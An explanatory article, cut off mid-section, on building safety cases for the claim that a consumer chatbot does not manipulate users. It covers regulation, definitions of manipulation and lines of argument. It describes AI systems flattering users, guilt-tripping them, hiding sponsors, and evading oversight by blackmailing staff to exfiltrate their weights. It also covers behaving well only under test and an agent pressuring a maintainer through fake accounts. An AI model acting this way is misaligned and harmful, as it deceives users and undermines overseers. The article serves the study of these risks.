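# Safety cases for the claim that an AI system does not manipulate its users

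## What a safety case is and why one might be written about manipulation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers also call it an assurance case, especially when it concerns a property other than safety, such as security. The developer or operator usually writes it, a reviewer looks for faults, and an authority such as a regulator or company board decides whether the system may run. Safety cases have been routine in British nuclear power, railways, offshore oil and defence for decades. AI developers and government researchers have recently begun adapting them to large AI models. Such a case could support the claim that a chatbot does not manipulate its users.

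### Where the method came from

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Until then, operators had shown that a plant was safe by complying with rules. Under the new approach, the regulator set goals and operators had to show how their plants met them. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a complicated system know best how to make it safe, and that written rules fall behind in an industry that changes quickly.

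Other industries later adopted safety cases, usually after fatal accidents. Offshore oil and gas did so after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. High-rise housing was last, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The most cited definition comes from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes an argument that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Because the argument is limited to a specific environment, a safety case for an infusion pump on a hospital ward does not cover the same pump in an ambulance.

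The evidence that safety cases work is weaker than their wide use suggests. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review drew attention to how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible, not because anyone has shown conclusively that it works. The best reason for writing a safety case is therefore the modest one that it opens the developer's reasoning to criticism.

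### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. The top claim is the one the whole case supports. Evidence is a record that establishes facts people can trust, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that connects evidence to a claim, explaining why the evidence, if sound, makes the claim believable. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

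A baker could write a miniature case in four lines:

- Claim: This cake is safe to serve to a guest with a nut allergy.
- Argument: A cake is safe for her if no ingredient contains nuts and no nuts touched it in the kitchen.
- Evidence: The ingredient labels list no nuts, and the baker scrubbed the bowl and tin before starting.
- Defeater: The chocolate came from a factory that also packs hazelnuts.

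Given the defeater, the labels still list no nuts, but they no longer show that the chocolate is nut-free. Safety engineers call this undercutting. *Assurance Case Guidance* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) distinguishes it from two other kinds of challenge. Rebuttal is an argument for the opposite conclusion, for example that the cake must contain nuts because another guest with the same allergy ate a slice and fell ill. Undermining casts doubt on the evidence itself, for example by showing that the baker read the labels on last month's packets.

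A safety case can still succeed after someone finds a defeater. The baker can switch to chocolate from a nut-free factory, or narrow the claim and serve the cake to everyone else, but may not leave the chocolate out of the write-up. The working group, which belongs to a British professional network for safety engineers, advises authors to look for objections while they are still writing, because people trying to support a claim tend to collect the facts that fit. It also suggests keeping a record of answered objections so that later reviewers can see what someone has already tried. Assurance 2.0, a newer version of the method, makes much more use of such records.

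Real safety cases contain hundreds of claims, and an argument of that size is hard to follow in prose because it needs many cross-references and two readers can interpret it differently. Many authors therefore draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two common notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which the British firm Adelard maintains, uses the three parts above as its building blocks. Goal Structuring Notation calls a claim a "goal" and a piece of evidence a "solution", and it uses a "strategy" to explain how the author has split a large goal into smaller ones. Further symbols hold the context, the assumptions and the justifications. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?* describes the procedure as breaking goals into sub-goals until available evidence can support each one directly. In the baker's diagram, the top goal would split into one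 goal about ingredients and another about the kitchen, with the labels as evidence for the first and the scrubbing as evidence for the second. The context would be this cake, baked today from these packets, so the baker would need to review the argument before using a new brand of flour.

The choice of notation matters less than whether every claim has support. In a diagram, an unsupported claim is easy to spot because nothing appears beneath it, but a bad inference is harder to see because its arrow looks the same as any other.

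### How the method reached AI

Two papers published in 2024 did most to bring safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer and colleagues described a safety case as a reasoned account of why a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and noted that six British industries use safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, wrote that a developer would have to state the scope within which the case holds, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence. They put the burden of proof on the developer, meaning that reviewers should assume a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

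Buhl and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account could use. Their sample objective was to keep the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument was that the model could not cause such a disaster even if it tried, and the evidence included capability tests and reports from outside experts who had attacked the model. They also distinguished the safety case from the safety framework, the company-wide policy in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and promises precautions once a model reaches them. A safety case concerns a single system, and it has to explain why following the framework would keep that system's risk acceptable, not just show that the company followed it.

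By 2026 safety cases had moved into policy documents. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that the International AI Safety Report takes its definition from the 2024 papers. They also note that the UK AI Security Institute has produced templates and sketches, including one for arguing that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. The method is also spreading to more ordinary systems. Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, worked through a safety case for an AI tool that helps a government evaluate tenders.

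Some safety engineers, including Feakins and colleagues, object that the AI versions mostly begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues for release. An aeroplane, by contrast, is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and the test flights are one check among many. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases has bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risk throughout development. The engineers' objection is especially important for manipulation, because how a chatbot influences users depends largely on what its developer rewarded in training, before anyone tests the finished product.

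### Who asks for an argument about manipulation

Persuasion is any influence meant to change what a person believes or does, including giving them good reasons. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason. If a friend wants you to sell your car, showing you the repair bills is persuasion without manipulation, while keeping you up until two in the morning calling you selfish is manipulation. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about many cases in between.

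The example assistant is a hypothetical consumer chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a day, remembers past chats, and earns money from paid subscriptions and from advertising on a free tier. Its developer has reasons to want users to stay longer, upgrade and buy advertised products. A regulator, a journalist or a worried parent might reasonably ask how the developer knows that the assistant does not manipulate users into doing so.

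A version of that question already has official standing in the European Union. The AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code or by other means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act's duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which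 the Commission can enforce them.

For each of the four risks, a signatory has to write scenarios of how harm could occur, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and keep monitoring after release. It must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin in case, for example, the tests missed some of what the model can do. Before the model goes on sale, the signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, whose required contents closely match the parts of a safety case.

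| Part of a safety case | What the provider must document |
|---|---|
| Scope | How people use the model and how the provider expects them to use it; the principles it should follow; its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) |
| Top claim | That the risks from the model are acceptable |
| Argument | A detailed justification for that judgement, including the safety margins |
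| Evidence | All relevant test results, with the method and scoring, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test |
| Defeaters | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding; uncertainties about use; limits of the safeguards |

A provider that filled in this table for manipulation would have most of a safety case, but its top claim would differ slightly from the one that matters to the example assistant's users. Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as a strategic attempt to distort what people do or believe, aimed either at very many people or at those who make especially important decisions. An assistant that plays on one lonely man's guilt to keep him subscribed may fall outside that definition, although doing the same across millions of conversations arguably falls within it. Providers must also define the tiers by a model's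 capabilities, but including its tendencies is optional. This is a problem because a mediocre model might manipulate people in small ways far more often than a very capable one. The chapter also applies to models rather than finished products, so the assessment covers memory and advertising only as features of the setting that the provider could reasonably foresee.

Developers' own frameworks have a similar focus. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company has tested models, including Gemini 3 Pro, against this threshold. Such thresholds and tests could supply evidence for a safety case about the example assistant, but someone would still have to argue from those tests to the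 claim that the product, with its memory and its subscription prompts, does not manipulate its ordinary users.

Researchers outlined a safety case framework for manipulation in 2025, but it is not a finished case for a product on sale. A finished case could exist without being public. The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, and signatories publish only a summary, if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove commercially sensitive material from that summary.

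### Why manipulation is harder to argue about than a broken part

Classical safety cases depend on predictability. Lee and colleagues describe how engineers usually build to a precise specification, list the ways each component can fail, and rely on the same input producing the same output. If a brake fails to stop a train within the required distance, the failure is easy to see. AI models already fit this pattern poorly, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and an outside supplier may change the model underlying a product without the product's owner having any say. Manipulation adds further difficulties.

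Whether a message is manipulative depends a lot on the user's state of mind. Suppose the example assistant truthfully writes, "This discount ends tonight." That is useful to a user who has been comparing plans for a week, but a user who is panicking about money may feel pressured by it. The assistant's words are the same in both conversations, so a tester can't tell from its output alone whether it manipulated anyone.

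Manipulation can also look like help. An assistant that remembers a user's divorce and asks how she is coping may be doing what she wants, repeating a pattern that training reinforced because users who are asked such questions return more often, or both. Nobody at the company need have intended to reinforce that pattern. European lawmakers acknowledged in Recital 29 of the AI Act (as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort someone's behaviour, and that the harm may build up over time. A safety case that covered only bad intent, or only single conversations, would miss a good deal of manipulation.

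The victim may also never notice the manipulation. Samwald and colleagues single out influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. This weakens a kind of evidence that other industries depend on, the record of faults and complaints. Ten years without passengers reporting a brake failure is some evidence that the brakes are safe. If the example assistant's users report no manipulation, the assistant may be honest, or it may manipulate them too well for them to notice. Checking random conversations does not easily solve this problem. If the assistant manipulated a user in one of every 100,000 conversations, it would manipulate 100 people a day. A reviewer who read 10,000 random conversations and judged every one correctly would still have about a 90% chance of finding no manipulation.

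## Deciding what the case must claim

Before a developer can show that its chatbot rarely manipulates people, it has to decide which conversations count as manipulation. Suppose the chatbot makes a lonely user feel guilty about logging off. Some published definitions would include this, while others would exclude it because the user can see what the chatbot is doing, or because losing ten minutes is not a serious harm. The definition also determines what evidence the developer must collect, such as transcripts, user surveys or its records of what it rewarded in training.

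### Rival definitions of manipulation

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) groups most proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion, and it describes problems with all three. If "bypassing reason" means bypassing deliberation entirely, it fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it to work, but it leaves out guilt trips, flattery and nagging, because the target of a guilt trip, for example, still deliberates. If it means any influence that is not a reason, it includes gruesome anti-smoking pictures and wearing a clean shirt to a job interview, which few people would call manipulative.

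Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation more precisely. In their account, a manipulator deliberately influences someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, in a way the person does not notice and could not easily discover. The weakness may be a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or something personal, such as money worries that a company has inferred from a customer's data. A developer who adopted this definition would need evidence about what users knew, which is hard to collect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that users may be mistaken about how a system works, and that asking them whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

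The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. He gives the example of Zaire, an online marketer nearing 30 who sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt whether she should remain childless. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the target saw through it, so the verdict would depend on the victim's alertness rather than the manipulator's conduct. A chatbot developer could exploit such a requirement by announcing in its terms of service that the assistant may appeal to users' emotions, and then arguing that nothing is hidden. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to use guilt openly have usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. That is hard to believe of a father who spends all weekend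 telling his daughter outright that her trip to New York will make her parents sick with fear.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as an attempt to put someone in a faulty state of mind: a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or attention fixed on something that hardly matters to the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a trickery account. It covers excessive guilt well and does not require secrecy. It fits nagging and peer pressure less well, because the target may see everything accurately and simply give in. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including acting against one's own better judgement. A developer who used it would need a standard for the right belief, or the right amount of guilt, in each conversation, which is feasible for a drug's side effects but much less so for a user's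 feelings about her mother.

Klenk's definition depends on the manipulator's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to make another person do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. A car salesman who would say anything to close the sale is manipulating the buyer, even if the car happens to suit her, but one who mentions low running costs because she drives a lot is not. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness" but later changed the term to "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested lazy people rather than schemers.

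The relevant evidence here would be how a company chose its methods. If a product team tried twenty messages and kept the one that sold the most subscriptions, without asking whether it told users anything relevant, the team's records would support a finding of manipulation. The drawback is that this definition is broad. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate young children, often permissibly, and an assistant's cheerful greeting might also count as manipulation if the developer kept it only because users liked it. A safety case that counted every cheerful greeting could never show a low rate of manipulation.

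Carroll and colleagues do not choose one definition. They describe four properties that a definition might use:

- Incentive: influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to influence them.
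- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

An analyst can look for an incentive to manipulate by diagramming how the system's actions affect its reward and checking whether any path runs through the user's beliefs or habits. Such a path does not prove that the system manipulates anyone, since it may never have learned the tactic during training. Harm is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system, and people change anyway. A news service that leaves its readers better informed has changed their beliefs without wronging them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert, but they leave open how much a person must be unaware of.

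*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation specifically for AI outputs. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do; if it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and if it is likely to damage the person's decision-making. The definition does not mention intent, secrecy or success.

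The same paper separates process harm, the wrong done by the way a person is influenced, from outcome harm, the damage that follows. In its account, manipulation always involves process harm. Outcome harm can also follow from honest persuasion, as when an assistant gives a user sound reasons to eat better and she then develops an eating disorder. Many philosophers describe the process harm as a loss of autonomy, but *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply by Klenk and Hancock to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. If so, anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy would have to test for it. A safety case can avoid this dispute by counting manipulative messages and making no claim about autonomy.

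### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but the ban is much narrower than the philosophers' definitions of manipulation. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

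The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed interpreting it through Carroll and colleagues' ideas of incentive, intent and covertness. But *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the law as passed, concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory text, states that a company need not have intended significant harm. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, which Susser and colleagues would not call manipulation. Ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not banned merely because it persuades, and lawful psychological treatment is also exempt.

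The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, use a general-purpose chatbot as one example. If such a chatbot is likely to manipulate people into significant harm, the provider must take proportionate precautions before release, such as safer design, restrictions on use and more control for users. The Commission favours a narrow reading of the bans because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

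Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding in *Prohibited practices* and says that each situation needs its own assessment. There is also little enforcement practice to learn from so far. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2, 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported in early 2026 that none had announced any action.

A safety case that dealt only with Article 5 would be difficult to support with experiments. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on participants, so they measure smaller changes in belief and behaviour. They also point out that harms that barely matter to one person may add up to a large harm across a society. For a product with millions of users, that is a strong reason for the safety case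 to cover smaller harms than the law does.

### Four difficult cases

The definitions disagree about quite ordinary conversations:

- Flattery: A user shows an assistant a mediocre business plan and it calls the plan outstanding, a habit it acquired because the people who rated its answers in training liked praise.
- The hidden sponsor: A user asks which mattress to buy. Everything the assistant tells him is true, but it lists only the strengths of one brand, whose maker is secretly paying for the recommendation.
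- The guilty reminder: An assistant tells a patient, "Your daughter will be so upset if you end up in hospital again. Please take your tablet."
- The goodbye: A user says good night to a companion bot, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, and it answers, "Already? I'll just be here on my own."

None of the authors above ruled on these cases, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions.

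| Case | Hidden influence (Susser) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Manipulative output (El-Sayed) | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Doubtful, because nobody may have intended it | Yes | Yes, if a training process can be indifferent | Yes, if it affects a decision | Only if serious harm is likely |
| Hidden sponsor | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Rarely |
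| Guilty reminder | No | Only if the guilt is excessive | Depends on why the developer chose guilt | Probably | No |
| Goodbye | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if chosen to keep people online | Yes | Only if serious harm builds up |

Whether the flattery case counts as manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intent. Nobody at the company wanted people to overrate their business plans, but this user now holds a false belief about his because praise earned good ratings. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery among the features that build trust and rapport, which can help honest persuasion as well as manipulation. A compliment on someone's holiday photographs would rarely matter, but praise for a plan on which the user is about to risk his house would, and it might even meet Article 5's harm test.

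The definitions come closest to agreeing on the hidden sponsor. This case also shows why checking an assistant's facts is not enough. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see, which fits the mattress advice exactly. In one controlled trial, even experts followed an agent's hidden bias. Klenk's definition might not cover the sponsor, because a sponsor who insisted on mentioning only features that mattered to this buyer would care about showing him reasons, although only the reasons in favour. An unsuitable mattress is hardly the significant harm that Article 5 requires, but secret advertising may still break consumer law, which applies alongside the Act.

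People are likely to disagree most about the guilty reminder, because the tactic is open and the result is good. Whether the guilt is excessive depends on the facts. A man who has already been in hospital for missing his tablets has some reason to think of his daughter, while a woman who is an hour late with a vitamin pill does not. El-Sayed and colleagues list stirring up negative emotions as a manipulative strategy. Under Klenk's definition, the reminder would be manipulative despite the developer's good intentions if the developer chose guilt simply because it got people to take more of their tablets.

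Many philosophers would add that a good enough result can outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone. That could justify the reminder without showing that it isn't manipulative, so a safety case should count the reminder as manipulation before defending it. Consent can change whether the reminder is manipulation at all. Carroll and colleagues consider a person persuaded rather than manipulated if they know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it. This would include a patient who asked the assistant to nag him about his daughter.

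Any user can tell that the companion bot's reply is an attempt to keep her talking, so in that sense it is open. But she may not know that the bot uses the line because it kept other people online (see the later discussion of companion apps). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes some versions of the hidden-influence view that require only that the manipulator's purpose be hidden. Under these versions, the reply is manipulative. One late night is too little harm for Article 5, but the recital includes harms that accumulate, so months of lost sleep and neglected friends might be enough.

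### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

A language model may have no intentions in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or time on the platform. It could end up with tactics that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers might answer that manipulation never required intent, and others that the algorithm manipulates nobody because manipulation does require it. Between these positions, some hold that machines manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence. Others attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

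Even among humans, manipulation may not require conscious intent. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does so, and that she may be unaware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who tries to make neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents, although she does not consciously intend this. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk includes generative AI among the sources of influence that are neither intended nor accidental.

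Carroll and colleagues see a drawback in dropping intent altogether, because accidents would then count as manipulation. For example, a system trying out random behaviour during training might produce a manipulative message once and never again. They define intent without assuming anything about minds, and they stress that using this definition does not relieve designers of responsibility. Researchers could test for intent in this sense by changing how simulated users respond to a tactic and seeing whether the system changes tactics to keep its influence. If the assistant switches to flattery when guilt stops working, the switch is unlikely to be due to chance.

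If a message keeps a user up until two in the morning, she loses the same sleep whether or not anyone intended it. A safety case should therefore leave intent out of its definition of manipulation. It should still use signs of planning as evidence about future behavior, because a random slip may stay rare, but a tactic that the system adapts to keep effective probably will not.

El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is the best starting point for the example assistant, because a reviewer can apply it to a transcript without knowing what anyone intended, whether the user noticed or what happened next. It needs one addition to deal with hidden sponsors, whose influence a transcript may not reveal. For the purposes of this case, a conversation contains manipulation if at least one of the assistant's messages meets both of these conditions:

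- It is likely to change or reinforce what the user believes or does by exploiting a bias or an emotion, by misrepresenting something, or by concealing an interest that the assistant serves.
- It is likely to weaken the user's own judgement in doing so.

The developer should also publish its rulings on difficult cases, so that people who would rule differently can see what it counted. Here, flattery counts as manipulation when the user is relying on the assessment to make a decision, and the guilty reminder counts unless the user asked for reminders of that kind. The sponsored mattress advice and the companion bot's goodbye both count. Any wording will leave some borderline cases. Shlomo Cohen, one of the philosophers in the encyclopedia's survey, argues that there is no clear boundary between manipulation and ordinary influence. Anne Barnhill and Cass Sunstein hold that people can identify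 and restrict the features they object to without an agreed definition.

### Fixing the scope

The same model might run a tax helpline and a companion app, so a low rate of manipulation for the model alone would be weak evidence about either product. A product may add memory, for example, which lets the model personalise its replies. El-Sayed and colleagues find little harm in personalisation itself, since fitting good reasons to a person's circumstances is part of reasoning with her. But fearmongering works better on anxious people, and an assistant that remembers past chats may have a record of who is anxious. The example assistant's case therefore covers the whole product: everything the assistant writes, and the sponsored suggestions and upgrade offers that appear inside a conversation.

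Instructions can also change a model's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, could behave manipulatively when prompted to. This matters for developers who let other businesses, often called operators, build services on a model and write their own instructions for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should build in safeguards and exclude prohibited uses in their contracts, and businesses that deploy the system should not bypass those safeguards. The example assistant's developer writes all the instructions itself, so its case can list them. If the developer later allowed outside operators, it would need evidence that their instructions could not make the assistant manipulative.

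Users differ in how easily they can be influenced. El-Sayed and colleagues mention age, mental health, personality and knowledge of the subject as factors, and financial or emotional desperation may also make people easier to pressure. The claim should cover these more susceptible users as well as typical adults, who are the easiest to recruit for experiments. The example assistant is meant for adults, but its case has to include teenagers because some will predictably sign up.

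Evidence from one country may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and found significant differences between countries and between topics. A developer that has tested its assistant only in English should either limit the claim to English or test the other languages. The example claim covers every language the assistant is available in, which makes testing more expensive but includes all users in the case.

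A claim about single conversations can miss manipulation that happens over months. El-Sayed and colleagues note that long interactions let influence build in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommendation system cannot addict someone in one step but might do so over many. Suppose the assistant mentions once a week that a user's sister sounds unsupportive. Each remark could pass as sympathy, but after half a year the user may have stopped calling her. Reviewers should therefore read each conversation together with the user's earlier ones, and count it as manipulative if a message in it is manipulative in that context.

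The claim also needs an expiry date, at most six months away for the example assistant. If the developer replaces the model, changes how memory works or starts selling a new kind of advertisement, it has to review the case at once, because the old evidence is about an earlier version of the product.

People who never use an assistant can still be its targets. A user may ask it to draft a message to his ex-wife, then send it unchanged. In *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, Klenk warns that generative AI increases the risk of "unwitting manipulation" by people with no malign intentions. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools on its own, can also reach outsiders directly. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The example assistant's top claim covers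 only its users, so its developer needs a separate claim about everyone else.

### The example assistant's top claim

The simplest top claim for the example assistant would be that it never manipulates anyone, but a single bad transcript would refute that and no amount of testing could establish it. The developer makes a claim about frequency instead:

> Over the next six months, fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations contain manipulation of the user by the assistant, at 95% confidence.

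The confidence level accounts for sampling error, which arises because nobody can read every conversation. If the developer drew many random samples and calculated an upper limit for the rate from each, about 95% of those limits would be at or above the true rate. The confidence level does not account for labeling mistakes or for the chance that the assistant's behavior might change later, so the developer needs a separate argument to support the words "over the next six months".

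Because the assistant holds 10 million conversations a day, a threshold of one in 10,000 permits up to 1,000 manipulative conversations a day, or about 182,000 over the six months. The threshold is illustrative. It was chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and does not imply that manipulating 1,000 people a day is acceptable. A real developer would have to defend its number by describing what happens to those people and what it would take to protect more of them.

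Because the claim concerns an average over six months, it could also be true despite some very bad days. If a faulty update made the assistant manipulative in 1% of conversations for one day, it would affect 100,000 conversations, a little over half of the six-month allowance.

An average can also hide an unfair distribution. Imagine that 1% of the assistant's conversations, or 100,000 a day, are with people in acute distress. If each day's 1,000 manipulative conversations were all with these people, their rate would be 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit, while everyone else's would be zero. This is plausible because a system that learns which appeals work will also learn that some work best on people who are frightened or alone. The manipulative conversations could even be with the same 1,000 people every day for half a year.

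The rate doesn't account for severity. A conversation that pushes someone into buying an overpriced mattress counts the same as one that talks a suicidal user out of telling her family. An assistant could therefore improve its rate while becoming more dangerous, if it used much less petty flattery but began to seriously isolate a few users from other people. The developer can reduce the problem by adding claims to the case, such as a stricter limit for conversations with minors and people in crisis, a cap on how often any one user is manipulated, and a much lower limit for manipulation likely to cause serious harm. The developer also needs a separate argument about Article 5, which contains no permitted rate, so an assistant could stay well below 1 in 10,000 and still break the law.

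## Choosing a line of argument

To support the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations contain manipulation, the example assistant's developer can choose from four lines of argument:

- Inability: the system could not manipulate people effectively even if it tried.
- Safeguards: the system might try, but something would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could manipulate people but is not disposed to.
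- Incentives: nothing in the system's training or the company's business rewards manipulation.

The arguments that an AI system does not manipulate its users resemble those a bank could make that a clerk will not steal: he has no key to the vault, the cameras would catch him, he is honest, or he would gain nothing by it. The first argument works for a junior clerk but not for a manager, who has a key. Similarly, as models improve, it becomes harder for developers to argue that they are unable to manipulate users.

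### A framework written for a company's own staff

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) builds inability, safeguards and trustworthiness into a safety case framework for manipulation of a developer's employees, not the public. It considers a system that works inside the company that made it, has picked up unintended goals, and manipulates staff into helping it escape supervision. The system might, for example, blackmail an engineer or spend months convincing a safety team that monitoring holds up valuable research. The framework is mainly meant to prevent the system from getting its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, onto an outside server. The paper's example limit for that is one chance in a million per year.

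Whether a system's users are a company's employees or the public affects every line of argument. A company can train its employees to recognise manipulation, interview them and restrict what any one of them can do, but it can do little of this with the public. It also has a strong incentive to stop a system that is working against it. But if the example assistant used guilt to sell subscriptions, the developer would profit, so the case has to show that the developer would intervene anyway.

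The framework's direct inability argument is that the model fails when testers do their best to make it manipulate people. A model that has learned to refuse such requests would fail even if it were able to manipulate people, so the testers use a version without that training, train the model further to manipulate, or write prompts that get round its refusals. They need human participants and should compare the model's results with people's results on the same tasks. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest an example standard of 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task.

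Meeting that standard would take thousands of participants per task if each attempt used a new one. If the true success rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 1% only after about 4,600 attempts. With one success, the test would need about 6,600. Even if met, the standard would be too loose for a mass-market product. An assistant that tried to manipulate the user in all of its 10 million daily conversations, and succeeded in 0.1% of them, would succeed 10,000 times a day, while the example's top claim allows only 1,000.

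The indirect argument is that the model lacks some ability that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues list three: situational awareness (knowing where it is running and who controls what), strategic planning, and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and feel). They consider this argument weaker than direct testing because the list may be incomplete, and because a model that plans badly but reads people well could still manipulate someone in a short conversation. The argument is weaker still for a consumer chatbot. A companion bot needs neither strategic planning nor situational awareness to make a user feel guilty for saying good night, because it can reuse a sentence that kept other users online.

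The safeguards argument, also called control, is that measures around the system would prevent unacceptable harm even if the system were able and inclined to manipulate people.

They expect that arguments from inability and safeguards will eventually fail for sufficiently capable systems, leaving only arguments from trustworthiness, but they judge current evidence of trustworthiness too weak to support a case by itself. A model may behave well in a staged temptation only because it recognises the test, and in training only because it knows it is being trained. This is a serious problem for an employer who fears one catastrophic act. The example assistant's developer has an easier task, because its claim is about how often the assistant manipulates users, and it has millions of real conversations a day from which to estimate that rate.

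### Why inability fails for a leading model

In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues thought safety cases for the models of the time could rely on inability, because those models probably could not carry out an advanced attack on a company. But influencing an ordinary person in a chat is much easier, and leading models are now very good at it.

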